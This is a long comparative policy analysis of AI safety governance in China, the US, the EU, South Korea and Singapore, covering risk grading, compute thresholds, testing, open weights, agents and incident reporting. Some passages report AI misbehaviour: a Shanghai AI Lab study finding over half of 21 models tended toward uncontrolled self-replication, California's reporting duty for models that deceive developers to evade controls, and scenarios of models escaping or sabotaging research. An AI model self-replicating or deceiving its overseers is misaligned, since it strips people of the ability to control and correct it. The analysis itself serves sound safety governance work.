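Grading a risk and deciding whether to accept it are separate steps. A hospital can rate a risk as major and still accept it because it has good safeguards or the alternative is worse. China has the most detailed scale, with five levels of seriousness and stronger measures for higher levels. The EU Code has no common scale, but its signatories commit to stopping if they judge a risk unacceptable. NIST leaves both steps to each organisation, while the laws of California, New York and South Korea mainly use numbers to set which companies have duties.

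### China: five levels for applications

In Framework 1.0, TC260 mentioned grading AI systems but gave no method. Framework 2.0 grades them by three factors: the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. SESEC translates the resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 keeps the three factors in the general principles of Framework 3.0. A booking tool for a dental practice would presumably rate low on all three factors, and an agent that runs a city's traffic lights would presumably rate higher because it acts by itself in a sensitive setting and affects millions of people.

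Grading a risk on three factors requires rules for combining them. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0 in September 2025, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on grading, as Sheehan and Singer reported. Its secretariat published the draft on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), a developer or operator first classifies an application by its scenario, capabilities and task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or autonomous control. The developer or operator then estimates how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. If the results differ, the strictest one determines the overall level.

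This rule prevents a company from offsetting one grave danger by listing many small ones. Suppose a company rates its medical chatbot as moderate for privacy, considerable for misleading patients and major for missing emergencies. Numbered from 1 to 5, these ratings average 3, but the chatbot would get a 4 under the draft standard. The disadvantage is that almost any medical application could seriously hurt someone, so the upper levels may include too many applications to help regulators decide where to look first.

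Scale of use isn't one of the draft's three classification dimensions, although it could still affect the estimate of severity. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* and China Briefing both give 13 September 2027 as the closing date for comments. China Briefing takes the long consultation as a sign that TC260 expects substantial input from industry. The year may be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after the draft came out.

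Under TC260's draft practice guide of January 2026, an organisation that builds or runs an application assesses the maturity of its safety capability, and its maturity level must be at least as high as the application's grade. If a hospital's agent has a grade of 4 and the supplier's maturity is only 3, the supplier has to improve or the hospital has to find another supplier. Organisations repeat their safety tests every year, and also after a serious incident or a marked change in scenario, intelligence or scale. If the safety design no longer works, they return to the planning stage.

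Sector regulators will supply much of the detail. Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in Framework 2.0 rather general, and noted that its drafters wanted those regulators to adapt it. China Briefing reports that in July 2026 TC260 sought participants to write guides for finance, health care and broadcasting.

### NIST: each organisation sets its own limit

Organisations can use NIST's AI RMF 1.0 to rank risks, but it doesn't prescribe how much risk they should tolerate. Two hospitals could both follow the framework correctly and reach opposite decisions about the same agent for sorting emergency patients. If both found that it underrates 1 urgent patient in 1,000, one might accept it because its nurses underrate 3 in 1,000, while the other might reject it because its limit is 1 in 10,000.

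NIST has taken a similar approach to testing. Its draft AI 200-2, published in August 2026, offers a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one standard test, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

This flexibility suits a framework meant for every sector, since no single error rate could be right for both film recommendations and drug doses. It works less well when outsiders bear the harm, because a developer's own tolerance for risk is a poor guide to what they would accept. If a developer releases a model that could help someone start an epidemic, for example, the developer gets the revenue, while most of the risk falls on people who never used the model. ISO/IEC 23894 has the same weakness, because it also leaves the criteria to the organisation.

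### The EU: a compute figure, then tiers and a margin

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can try to show that the model isn't capable enough to justify that presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of, for example, its test results or number of users.

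Computing power determines only which models the extra duties cover. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a signatory of the Code normally defines tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), developers must also explain how these limits guide their decisions, and add safety margins in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards fail.

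Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer places a model in its cyber-offence tier if the model can break into 50% of a group of simulated company networks without human help. Its model scores 43%. The testers had only two weeks, and users may find better ways to instruct the model, so the developer has set a margin of 10 percentage points. It therefore treats the tier as reached at 40%, which the model has passed, and must have that tier's safeguards ready.

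The EU method also depends heavily on the company's judgement, because the developer chooses the test, the tier and the margin. Unlike NIST's framework, the Code requires the developer to write down its criteria and justify them to the AI Office, which makes it harder to move the limit after an inconvenient result. Company policies were often less precise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's May 2025 policy defined the limit of acceptable risk in qualitative terms.

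### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models" and places most of its duties on large developers. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with different definitions, including a training-cost threshold of $100 million and a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

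| Law | Training compute | Further conditions for the main duties | Extreme harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None; the Commission can also designate smaller models | No figure; significant effect on the EU market, able to spread at scale |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
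| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | As in California | As in California |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | At least 10²⁶ | The most advanced technology, and a serious, wide-ranging risk to life, safety or basic rights | No figure |

SB 53 counts a catastrophe only if it results from a model escaping control, giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares these laws up to June 2026, finds similar casualty and damage thresholds in all the current American state bills on frontier models. The EU's approach is broader and includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

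The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define how severe an event must be, but not how likely it must be before a developer has to worry about it. California's law covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, and lawyers could argue about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material. A developer therefore has to choose its own probability cutoff before it can use the harm threshold to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

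South Korea's compute figure comes from the decree that implements the AI Basic Act. The law's rules for "high-impact" uses apply regardless of model size.

### A hospital agent and an open-weight model

A hypothetical hospital uses an agent to decide the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. The agent runs on a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

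A start-up with annual revenue of $300 million has trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It plans to publish the weights and has no particular use in mind.

| Method | Hospital agent | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| China | Probably "major": a sensitive setting in which errors can kill | No application to grade yet; each later application gets its own level |
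| NIST | Acceptable if it meets the hospital's own limit | Acceptable if it meets the start-up's own limit |
| EU | High-risk use; the underlying model is far below the systemic-risk figure | Presumed systemic risk; the start-up sets tiers if it has signed the Code |
| California and New York | Outside the law | A frontier model, but the start-up is too small for most duties |
| South Korea | Probably a high-impact use | Exceeds the compute figure; safety duties if it meets the other conditions |

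The Chinese method works well for the hospital agent and can also account for wider use. If the agent underrates 1 urgent patient in 1,000 and the hospital sees 3,000 urgent patients a year, it makes three such errors a year. In 200 similar hospitals it would make 600, which is why Framework 3.0 includes scale of use. Under SB 53, these errors wouldn't count as a "catastrophe" even if a frontier model made them, because the injuries would come from many separate incidents.

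China's grading comes too late for the open-weight model because it applies only once someone has built an application, and by then nobody can recall the weights. The EU and South Korea look at the model itself, and the EU's duties begin before release. Most of California's rules don't apply to the start-up because its revenue is too low, though revenue has little bearing on what others could do with the model.

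If the start-up had used half as much data, training would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would probably be only slightly less capable and would still be well above the EU's threshold, but it would fall outside the compute rules of California, New York and South Korea.

### The case for and against compute thresholds

The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. Most capability tests need an existing model, which thieves might already be able to steal. Compute also costs little to measure, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies that can't afford such large training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, not to decide which safeguards they need.

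Critics, including Hooker (2024) in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reply that the link between compute and danger is loose and keeps changing. Developers constantly find ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the threshold in California's law and just above the one for the EU's presumption.

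A strong model can fall well below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

Training thresholds also leave out the computing power a finished model uses to work on a question. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total, but not this use. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, and about 88% when it used 172 times as much computing power, with no change in its training compute. A user with enough money can therefore get better performance from a model than its classification suggests.

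The American government also responded to Anthropic's Mythos model mainly because of the model's capability, not its training compute. CSIS reports that the model's ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable systems before release. The order that followed in June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme.

These objections are strong when compute is used to measure danger, but less so when it is used to decide which developers to question first. Developers tend to use efficiency gains to build better models, so the most capable models will probably remain above a fixed threshold. Models a year or two behind them, including open-weight ones, are the most likely to fall below it, and they can still be dangerous.

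A fixed threshold will also cover more and more models as computing power gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. If regulators raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, more of the efficient models will fall below it. The Commission can partly avoid this problem by designating smaller models individually. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can't add individual models.

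### Which documents say stop?

A company that must not release a model can still train it further and use it internally. A duty to pause development is stricter because it also stops work on the model. This difference matters for loss of control, since a model can escape or sabotage research before any customer has access to it. Advice to "take measures" does not require a company to withhold a model or pause development.

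Signatories to the EU Code commit to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, and then assess it again. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for a hypothetical developer based mainly on the Code's third draft, includes an "unacceptable" risk tier. The company itself decides whether its model has reached that tier. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power under the AI Act to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

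NIST's AI RMF 1.0 advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, until they can manage the risks sufficiently. The advice is voluntary, and each organisation judges for itself whether a catastrophic risk is present. The G7's Hiroshima Process code similarly says that organisations shouldn't develop or deploy advanced systems that pose unacceptable risks.

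In the general principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 calls for timely measures against risks to the public, national security and human survival, but doesn't mention a halt. The draft practice guide is more concrete. If an application narrowly fails its safety tests, the developer adjusts the model and tests again, and if it fails by a wide margin, the developer redesigns it. The guide also calls for emergency shutdown in major incidents. These steps can hold back a particular application, but they don't require the developer of the underlying model to stop training. Even applications at the highest level aren't banned, though they require a more capable organisation.

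American states considered stronger rules but did not adopt them. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act originally included a similar ban on deployment, but amendments removed it. CSIS found no shutdown duty in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use those assessments to decide on deployment, but leaves the decision to them. South Korea's compute-based duties likewise concern managing risks and responding to incidents.

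The most forceful American restriction of 2026 came from a different area of law, export control. On 12 June, according to CSIS, the federal government issued a directive blocking people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive did not restrict further development of the models.

Companies have promised more than most of these laws require. Twenty have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, pledging not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies that 12 companies published afterwards against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Almost none of the 12 had set a numerical limit on risk or named a capability at which they would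 pause development. If a company's policy doesn't define a stopping point, a law that requires the company to publish and follow that policy can't make it stop.

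## Which safety measures do they recommend, and to whom?

The frameworks share many recommendations for developers, such as choosing training data carefully, testing a model before release, securing its files, monitoring how people use it and preparing for emergencies. They differ in who has to act and how precise the instructions are. TC260 addresses everyone from ministries to chatbot users, while the EU Code and NIST's draft AI 800-1 concentrate on developers of large models.

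The table's Chinese entries combine Framework 3.0 with measures from versions 1.0 and 2.0 and from a guide to AI emergencies that TC260 released in September 2025. Most of the NIST entries come from the second draft of AI 800-1.

| Stage | China | NIST | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Use lawful sources; exclude sensitive weapons data (1.0 and 2.0) | Check for weapons information and personal data (Generative AI Profile) | Filter data where this reduces a systemic risk |
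| Training | Follow secure development rules; reduce bias (1.0) | Forecast dangerous capabilities and plan for them first | Run lighter tests at points fixed in advance |
| Testing before release | Company's own assessment, third-party verification, spot checks by regulators | Estimate how much the model adds to the risk of misuse | Evaluate fully, normally with outside testers too |
| Protection of model weights | Theft of weights is a listed risk (3.0) | Match security to the harm a thief could do | Name the attackers that security must stop |
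| Release | Label AI-generated content (2.0); explain the product's limits (1.0) | Release once the risk of misuse is under control | Release only if risks are acceptable; report to the AI Office |
| Monitoring | Watch inputs, outputs and traffic in real time (2025 guide) | Look for signs of misuse | Look for signs of systemic risk; give outside evaluators access |
| Incident reporting | Notify regulators of significant incidents (2025 guide) | Inform the people affected; no deadline | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days |
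| Emergency response | Form response teams, hold drills, suspend the service (2025 guide) | Be able to override or switch off the system (AI RMF) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

The EU's tests during training help developers notice early that a model is becoming dangerous, so they don't keep it on a poorly guarded server. For example, a developer might run a short set of hacking tests each time the computing power spent on a model doubles, and tighten security while training continues if the scores jump.

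Protecting model weights from theft matters most to companies that keep them secret. Several leading Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download, so those weights don't need this protection.

### China: pairing risks with remedies

TC260's technical remedies for the three classes of risk are mostly for companies. A chapter on governance follows, with measures that one company can't carry out alone: national planning, capacity, regulatory sandboxes, safety management and consensus-building.

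Version 1.0, for example, recommended both a technical and a governance measure for opaque algorithms. The technical measure was for developers to explain more clearly how a system is built and reaches its results. The governance measure was to promote research on explainability. A bank's supplier can record which facts a lending model used, but it can't be expected to solve the scientific problem of how large neural networks reason.

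Version 2.0 took a similar combination of measures against fake images and recordings, emphasising labels on AI-generated content and ways of tracing it. According to China Daily, TC260 also wanted detection tools used where fakes could be unusually damaging, such as in government announcements and when collecting evidence for courts. Forgers can remove labels, so courts need their own way to check whether evidence is real.

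The pairing helps readers find a remedy for each risk, but it doesn't show that the remedy is sufficient, especially for derivative risks, which get only one page of technical measures.

TC260 also divides duties among model developers, service providers and users, but its practical guidelines are organized by activity: developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. A provider may build, deploy and run applications, and a large technology company may do all four activities. In the Chinese text, the guidelines on use fill up to four pages, and those on developing models about two.

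Some of this division of responsibilities dates from version 1.0. Providers were to tell users what a product could and couldn't do, and users in important sectors were to be able to fall back on manual or traditional systems. CSET's archive, in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, classifies version 1.0 as applying primarily to the private sector. Version 3.0 also includes many measures for the state. 央视新闻 reports that public authorities are to concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal.

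Dividing duties this way reflects how companies sell AI, since a developer can't supervise every clinic that uses its model. But it also leaves room for disputes over who pays for harm, which a voluntary framework doesn't settle. If a clinic's chatbot recommends a wrong dose, the developer can blame the provider's instructions, the provider can blame the model, and both can blame the nurse for not checking.

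### The EU Code's ten commitments

The Code's measures follow a model from planning to its years on the market. In order, a signatory commits to:

1. Write a safety and security framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks, with an estimate of when its models will reach the next risk tier. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year and gives the AI Office access to it.
2. Identify the systemic risks.
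3. Analyse them, using published research, model evaluations, risk scenarios, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring after release.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed.
5. Apply safety mitigations. Examples are filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking what goes in and out, and opening access in stages.
6. Apply security mitigations, so that outsiders and disloyal employees can't steal or tamper with the model. At a minimum, these must address attackers who don't work for a state, as well as insiders.
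7. Send the AI Office a model report before release, with the evidence for the decision to proceed, and keep the report up to date.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, provide enough staff and computing power, and refrain from punishing employees who raise concerns.
9. Track serious incidents and report them.
10. Keep records for at least ten years, and publish summaries of the framework and model reports where other people need them to reduce systemic risks.

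The other nine commitments would be much weaker without the seventh, which requires a model report. A developer can describe an excellent procedure in its framework and then rush through it, but the report has to show what the developer did for a particular model. A company can still write a persuasive report about weak tests, so the report's value depends on whether the AI Office has specialists who can recognise weak testing.

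Security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This is sensible for a single company, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. It also means that when anyone releases a strong open-weight model, the duties no longer apply to any weaker closed model.

### Draft AI 800-1's seven objectives

NIST's draft covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents or loss of control. Its seven objectives are to anticipate misuse, plan how to manage it, manage the risk of theft, measure misuse risk, make sure that risk is under control before release, collect and respond to information about misuse after release, and be open about the risk.

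A thief could steal a model before its developer finishes testing it, so the developer has to base security decisions on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. If a company expects its next model to be much better at breaking into computer systems, it should strengthen its security before training the model, even though the forecast may turn out wrong.

The content is close to the EU's commitments on misuse, except that no official receives the results.

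### Who should test a model?

A company knows its own model best but loses money if tests delay the release, so the Code normally requires qualified independent testers in addition to the company's own. The company can skip outside testing only if the model is similar to one with an established safety record, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. After release, it must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model and promise not to sue them for research done in good faith.

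Developers have reasonable objections to outside testing. Testers often need a version of the model without its safeguards, and each additional person with access could leak it. Few people can test whether a model would help with biological weapons, and many of them already work for developers or governments. Developers could therefore easily document a failed search for outside testers, and might come to use the exception routinely.

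Another problem is that a tester that depends on a few large developers for its income has a reason not to annoy them. Publishing the methods and any limits on access would help, because other specialists could then see, for example, that a tester had only three days and no access to the model's reasoning.

China relies more on the state. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft version 3.0, told CCTV News that companies' own assessments should be combined with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. He also wanted the tests to change along with the technology. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark whose concerns include data leaks and hallucinations. A common benchmark makes companies comparable, but it also gives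 them all the same test to train for, which is a good reason to keep changing it, as Li wanted.

In the United States, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before trusted commercial partners receive it, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a company's news page. The government uses the time to check whether people could use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Canada's voluntary code has broader pre-release checks, since its signatories promise third-party audits before they release advanced systems to the public.

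A developer can't replace a government tester with a friendlier one, and officials may know about threats that private testers don't. But governments also have interests besides safety. Their intelligence services could use a model that finds software flaws, so foreign developers may hesitate to hand one over. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, suggested exploring how countries could recognise one another's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Developers would then not have to disclose the same model repeatedly, but each government would have to trust tests it didn't run.

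The EU's mix of private and government testing seems the most promising, because private testers do most of the work and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Its weakness is that developers can choose the private testers. The AI Office could reduce this problem by keeping a public list of qualified testers.

### Releasing the weights

Nobody can monitor or recall a model's weights once they are published, so half the measures in a typical framework stop working on the day of release. The rest have to be applied before then.

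Sheehan and Singer were unsatisfied with Framework 2.0's remedies for the abuse of open-source models. One remedy, checking more closely for inherited flaws, protects honest businesses but doesn't hinder criminals.

A presenter on CCTV News (央视新闻) described version 3.0's bans on certain conduct involving open-source models as red lines. The bans could help a Chinese company's lawyers explain to employees what they must not do. They are a weak defence against serious misuse, because a person planning a cyberattack has already decided to break the law, and many people who download Chinese models live outside China.

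China's binding rules leave much the same gap. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that the rules focus on service providers and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the group favoured "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and wanted Chinese developers to show better evidence for their safety measures. The recommendation deserves attention because some of its supporters work for companies it would restrict.

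The Chinese government has strong reasons to keep releases open. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that open weights compensate for a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers models to optimise their products for. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that China gains influence when companies around the world build on its technology. Because officials did not intervene in the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, it concludes that they did not see these releases as an unacceptable risk. Another possible explanation is that nobody had clear power to intervene.

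Cheung and Wang nonetheless see Beijing moving towards a tiered system, in which developers would release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. A review before release would fill much of the gap in the framework. It would be hard to keep a model in China if its weights were published, since anyone there who had the file could send it abroad. In practice, companies would have to provide access to the most sensitive models through their own servers.

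Chinese developers have begun to try options between fully releasing a model and withholding it. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered a staged release of GLM-5.3 and efforts to curb Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Concordia AI also analyzed China's new export controls and concluded that they would not end the release of open-weight models.

Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the EU exempts openly released models from some transparency duties, but not the most capable ones, those with systemic risk. This limit comes from the AI Act itself, so it also applies under the final Code.

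Under NIST's draft, a developer could first offer a model through its own servers, study how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release and rules out precedent and commercial pressure as reasons to publish.

A few technical defences keep working after a model is published, at least for a while. Researchers at South China University of Technology trained models to answer dangerous questions with harmless, irrelevant information, such as how to make coffee when a user asks about a bomb. Concordia AI explains that maliciously retraining such a model damages its general ability to follow instructions. The method outperformed others on several benchmarks, but attackers can use methods the benchmarks don't cover, and they have unlimited time to work on the model file.

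Open models also have safety benefits, since outside researchers can examine them and hospitals can use them without sending patient records to another company. These benefits support publishing ordinary models freely, but they are a weaker argument for publishing the most dangerous ones, which developers could share only with vetted researchers.

### Agents: permissions, identity, records and approval

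The longest appendix in TC260's Framework 3.0 covers AI agents and is three times as long as the one on grading. Singapore has a dedicated framework for agents. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists version 1.5, from June 2026, as the current edition. NIST is at an earlier stage, with a standards initiative and a project on agents' identity and authority.

All three begin with permissions. In Singapore, organisations first decide whether a task suits an agent. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* lists considerations such as access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. The organisation then limits the agent to the tools and data it needs. The building firm from the earlier example could let its agent prepare payments but not send them, and give it no access to personnel files.

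If the agent uses the finance director's login, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment. Singapore recommends giving each agent a traceable identity linked to a person who is accountable for it. NIST's project covers this too, along with keeping records that connect an agent's actions to the authority behind them. TC260 also lists identity and permissions among its agent risks.

They also agree on keeping a person in charge. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that organisations should define the points at which an agent needs human approval and allow agents to connect only to approved services. An earlier Chinese report on agents proposed limits on their behaviour and autonomy, and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI takes these proposals as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

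Requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions works only if that person has time to think. A clerk who must approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will soon approve most of them by reflex. If she has to approve only large payments and those to new suppliers, perhaps 15 a day, she can telephone a supplier when something looks odd. The firm is probably safer this way, even though the agent needs approval less often.

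Several agents working together are harder to manage than one, because each can stay within its permissions while the group does damage. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists systemic and multi-agent risks under a separate heading in its table of contents. The Chinese report proposes a standard on collaboration between agents, which could eventually be more specific.

Singapore also has the closest parallel to TC260's pairing of risks and remedies. GovTech's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* separates risks common to all agents from those that come with a particular capability, and matches each risk with technical controls. An organisation whose agent can't make payments can skip the controls for payments. The resulting list is shorter than a national catalogue and easier to apply to one product.

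### How quickly must companies report incidents?

Deadlines for reporting incidents range from an hour to 15 days. China's general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, are by far the strictest. They aren't specific to AI, but they cover AI companies as network operators.

| Rules | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | At least every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved; final report within 60 days after that |
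| SB 53 (California) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No fixed schedule |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | 72 hours | No fixed schedule |
| China's cybersecurity rules | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other companies, if the incident is serious enough | Full report within 30 days after the response ends |
| NIST AI RMF | No deadline | No deadline |

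The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Suppose thieves copy a developer's unreleased weights and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the EU Code has five days from learning of the theft to report it. In China the developer might have four hours, depending on how serious the breach is. California's law covers stolen weights only when the theft results in death or injury, so the company might not have to report this one at all, or might have to report it only after someone is injured, when the thieves may have had the model for months.

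California is stricter about deception. Developers there must report when, outside testing, a model deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. Early warnings of this kind would be especially useful to other developers.

Companies object that a report written within hours will contain mistakes and take engineers away from the repair. The first report should therefore require very little information, with the explanation collected later. A longer deadline is reasonable for a slow harm, such as bias in a lending model, but much less reasonable for a stolen model or a spreading cyberattack, where other companies could protect themselves if they knew.

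Reports to a regulator don't automatically reach those companies. Tang Ning, of a Chinese cybersecurity industry alliance, told 央视新闻 that industry bodies could pass incident notices on to customers and security firms without naming the company concerned. That anonymity would make companies less afraid to report.

### Emergency response, from data leaks to catastrophes

TC260's guide of 22 September 2025 is for companies that provide AI services. According to Concordia AI, the guide covers harmful or illegal content, data security failures, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Providers assign each incident one of four severity levels, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is in the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is in the second highest.

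If a health chatbot starts showing patients other people's records, for example, the company should already have a response team, have held drills and have monitoring that raises an alarm. The team then classifies the leak, starts the plan for that level, suspends the service and notifies the regulator. It may have to retrain the model before switching the service on again. Afterwards, the company investigates the cause and updates its manuals and training.

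The guide closely follows China's existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents, which many companies already know, but this also limits what it covers. It mentions AI-driven cyberattacks briefly, and doesn't cover AI help with weapons or loss of control over AI. If a model copied itself to an outside server, a company would have to classify the incident as a cyberattack, even though there was no attacker, or as a leak of the model itself.

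Researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab tested 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as when their computing resources were shrinking. Concordia AI reports that more than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The situations were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it is reason enough to decide in advance whom to call.

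Concordia AI thinks the guide's severity levels and reporting channels could later be used for such risks. Other Chinese proposals fill some of the gaps. The expert report for the World Internet Conference called for international procedures to halt dangerous experiments, and Zhou Hui proposed letting the State Council suspend high-risk systems. Both proposals matter because, although a company can switch off its own service, only a government could order several companies to stop at once.

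A catastrophe would also cross borders faster than diplomats usually work. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reported that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 on a communication channel for AI incidents, though neither agreed to slow development. AFP's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described a later attempt by the two presidents to make progress on setting up the hotline. It would be most useful if both countries had already agreed what counts as an incident. Under TC260's guide and California's law, an escaped model that had not yet hurt anyone might not count as one.

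## Do the voluntary frameworks explain how to carry them out?

Many of the measures in these frameworks take up a single sentence. A company that reads "test models regularly" still has to work out who runs the tests, what they look for and when to worry about the results. An instruction that a manager could hand straight to her staff answers five questions:

1. Who acts?
2. What do they do?
3. When do they do it?
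4. What evidence shows that they did it?
5. What result is good enough?

A complete version might read, "Two weeks before each release, the head of testing has an outside team send the model 500 dangerous requests. She files the transcripts and holds back the release if the model complies more than five times." This could still be a bad instruction, since 500 requests may be too few and five failures too many to allow. The questions only test whether people can follow a text, not whether following it would make anyone safer.

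None of the main frameworks fully specifies what result is good enough when a developer tests for dangerous capabilities. They differ in how much they leave to the developer's judgement.

### NIST's Playbook and profiles

The 72 subcategories of NIST's AI RMF 1.0 describe outcomes, such as a system being regularly evaluated for safety risks. The Playbook, an online companion from 2023, suggests ways to reach them. For each subcategory, it gives a short explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in the organisation's records and further reading. The suggested actions for safety include testing a system under stress and tracking several kinds of error. NIST does not set owners or deadlines, but a company can download the Playbook as a spreadsheet and add them to each line. NIST warns against treating the Playbook as a checklist or a set of steps to follow in full. The Playbook uses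 the numbering of version 1.0, so NIST will have to revise it if the final version 2.0 changes the subcategories.

A profile adapts the AI RMF to a particular purpose. Some profiles cover a single use, such as hiring. Others compare an organisation's present practice with its target. For example, if a bank tests its chatbot once, before launch, and wants to test it every month, its managers can use the difference to work out what to budget for. The Generative AI Profile covers one technology across all sectors. NIST cut the profile's suggested actions from more than 400 in the April 2024 draft to just over 200 in the final text. Each action has a code and a list of the risks it addresses, and NIST notes which kinds of staff or outsiders might take part.

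One of NIST's suggested actions is to "establish a test plan and response policy, before developing highly capable models", with periodic tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) and offensive cyber capabilities. A developer therefore knows what to write and by when, and can use the written plan as evidence that it took the action. NIST doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should trigger the response.

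NIST is more specific about cybersecurity, for which it has a long catalogue of controls. In August 2025 it proposed adapting that catalogue to AI systems, including agents. But a Congressional Research Service report updated in July 2026 found no known US government guidance specifically on agents, according to the news site Forkast.

### The two documents that EU signatories write

Each signatory of the EU Code writes a company-wide framework document that turns the Code's general commitments into instructions. It sets out when the developer will run lighter tests during training, the risk tiers and safety margins, the safeguards for each tier, and who is responsible for what. The developer must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before release.

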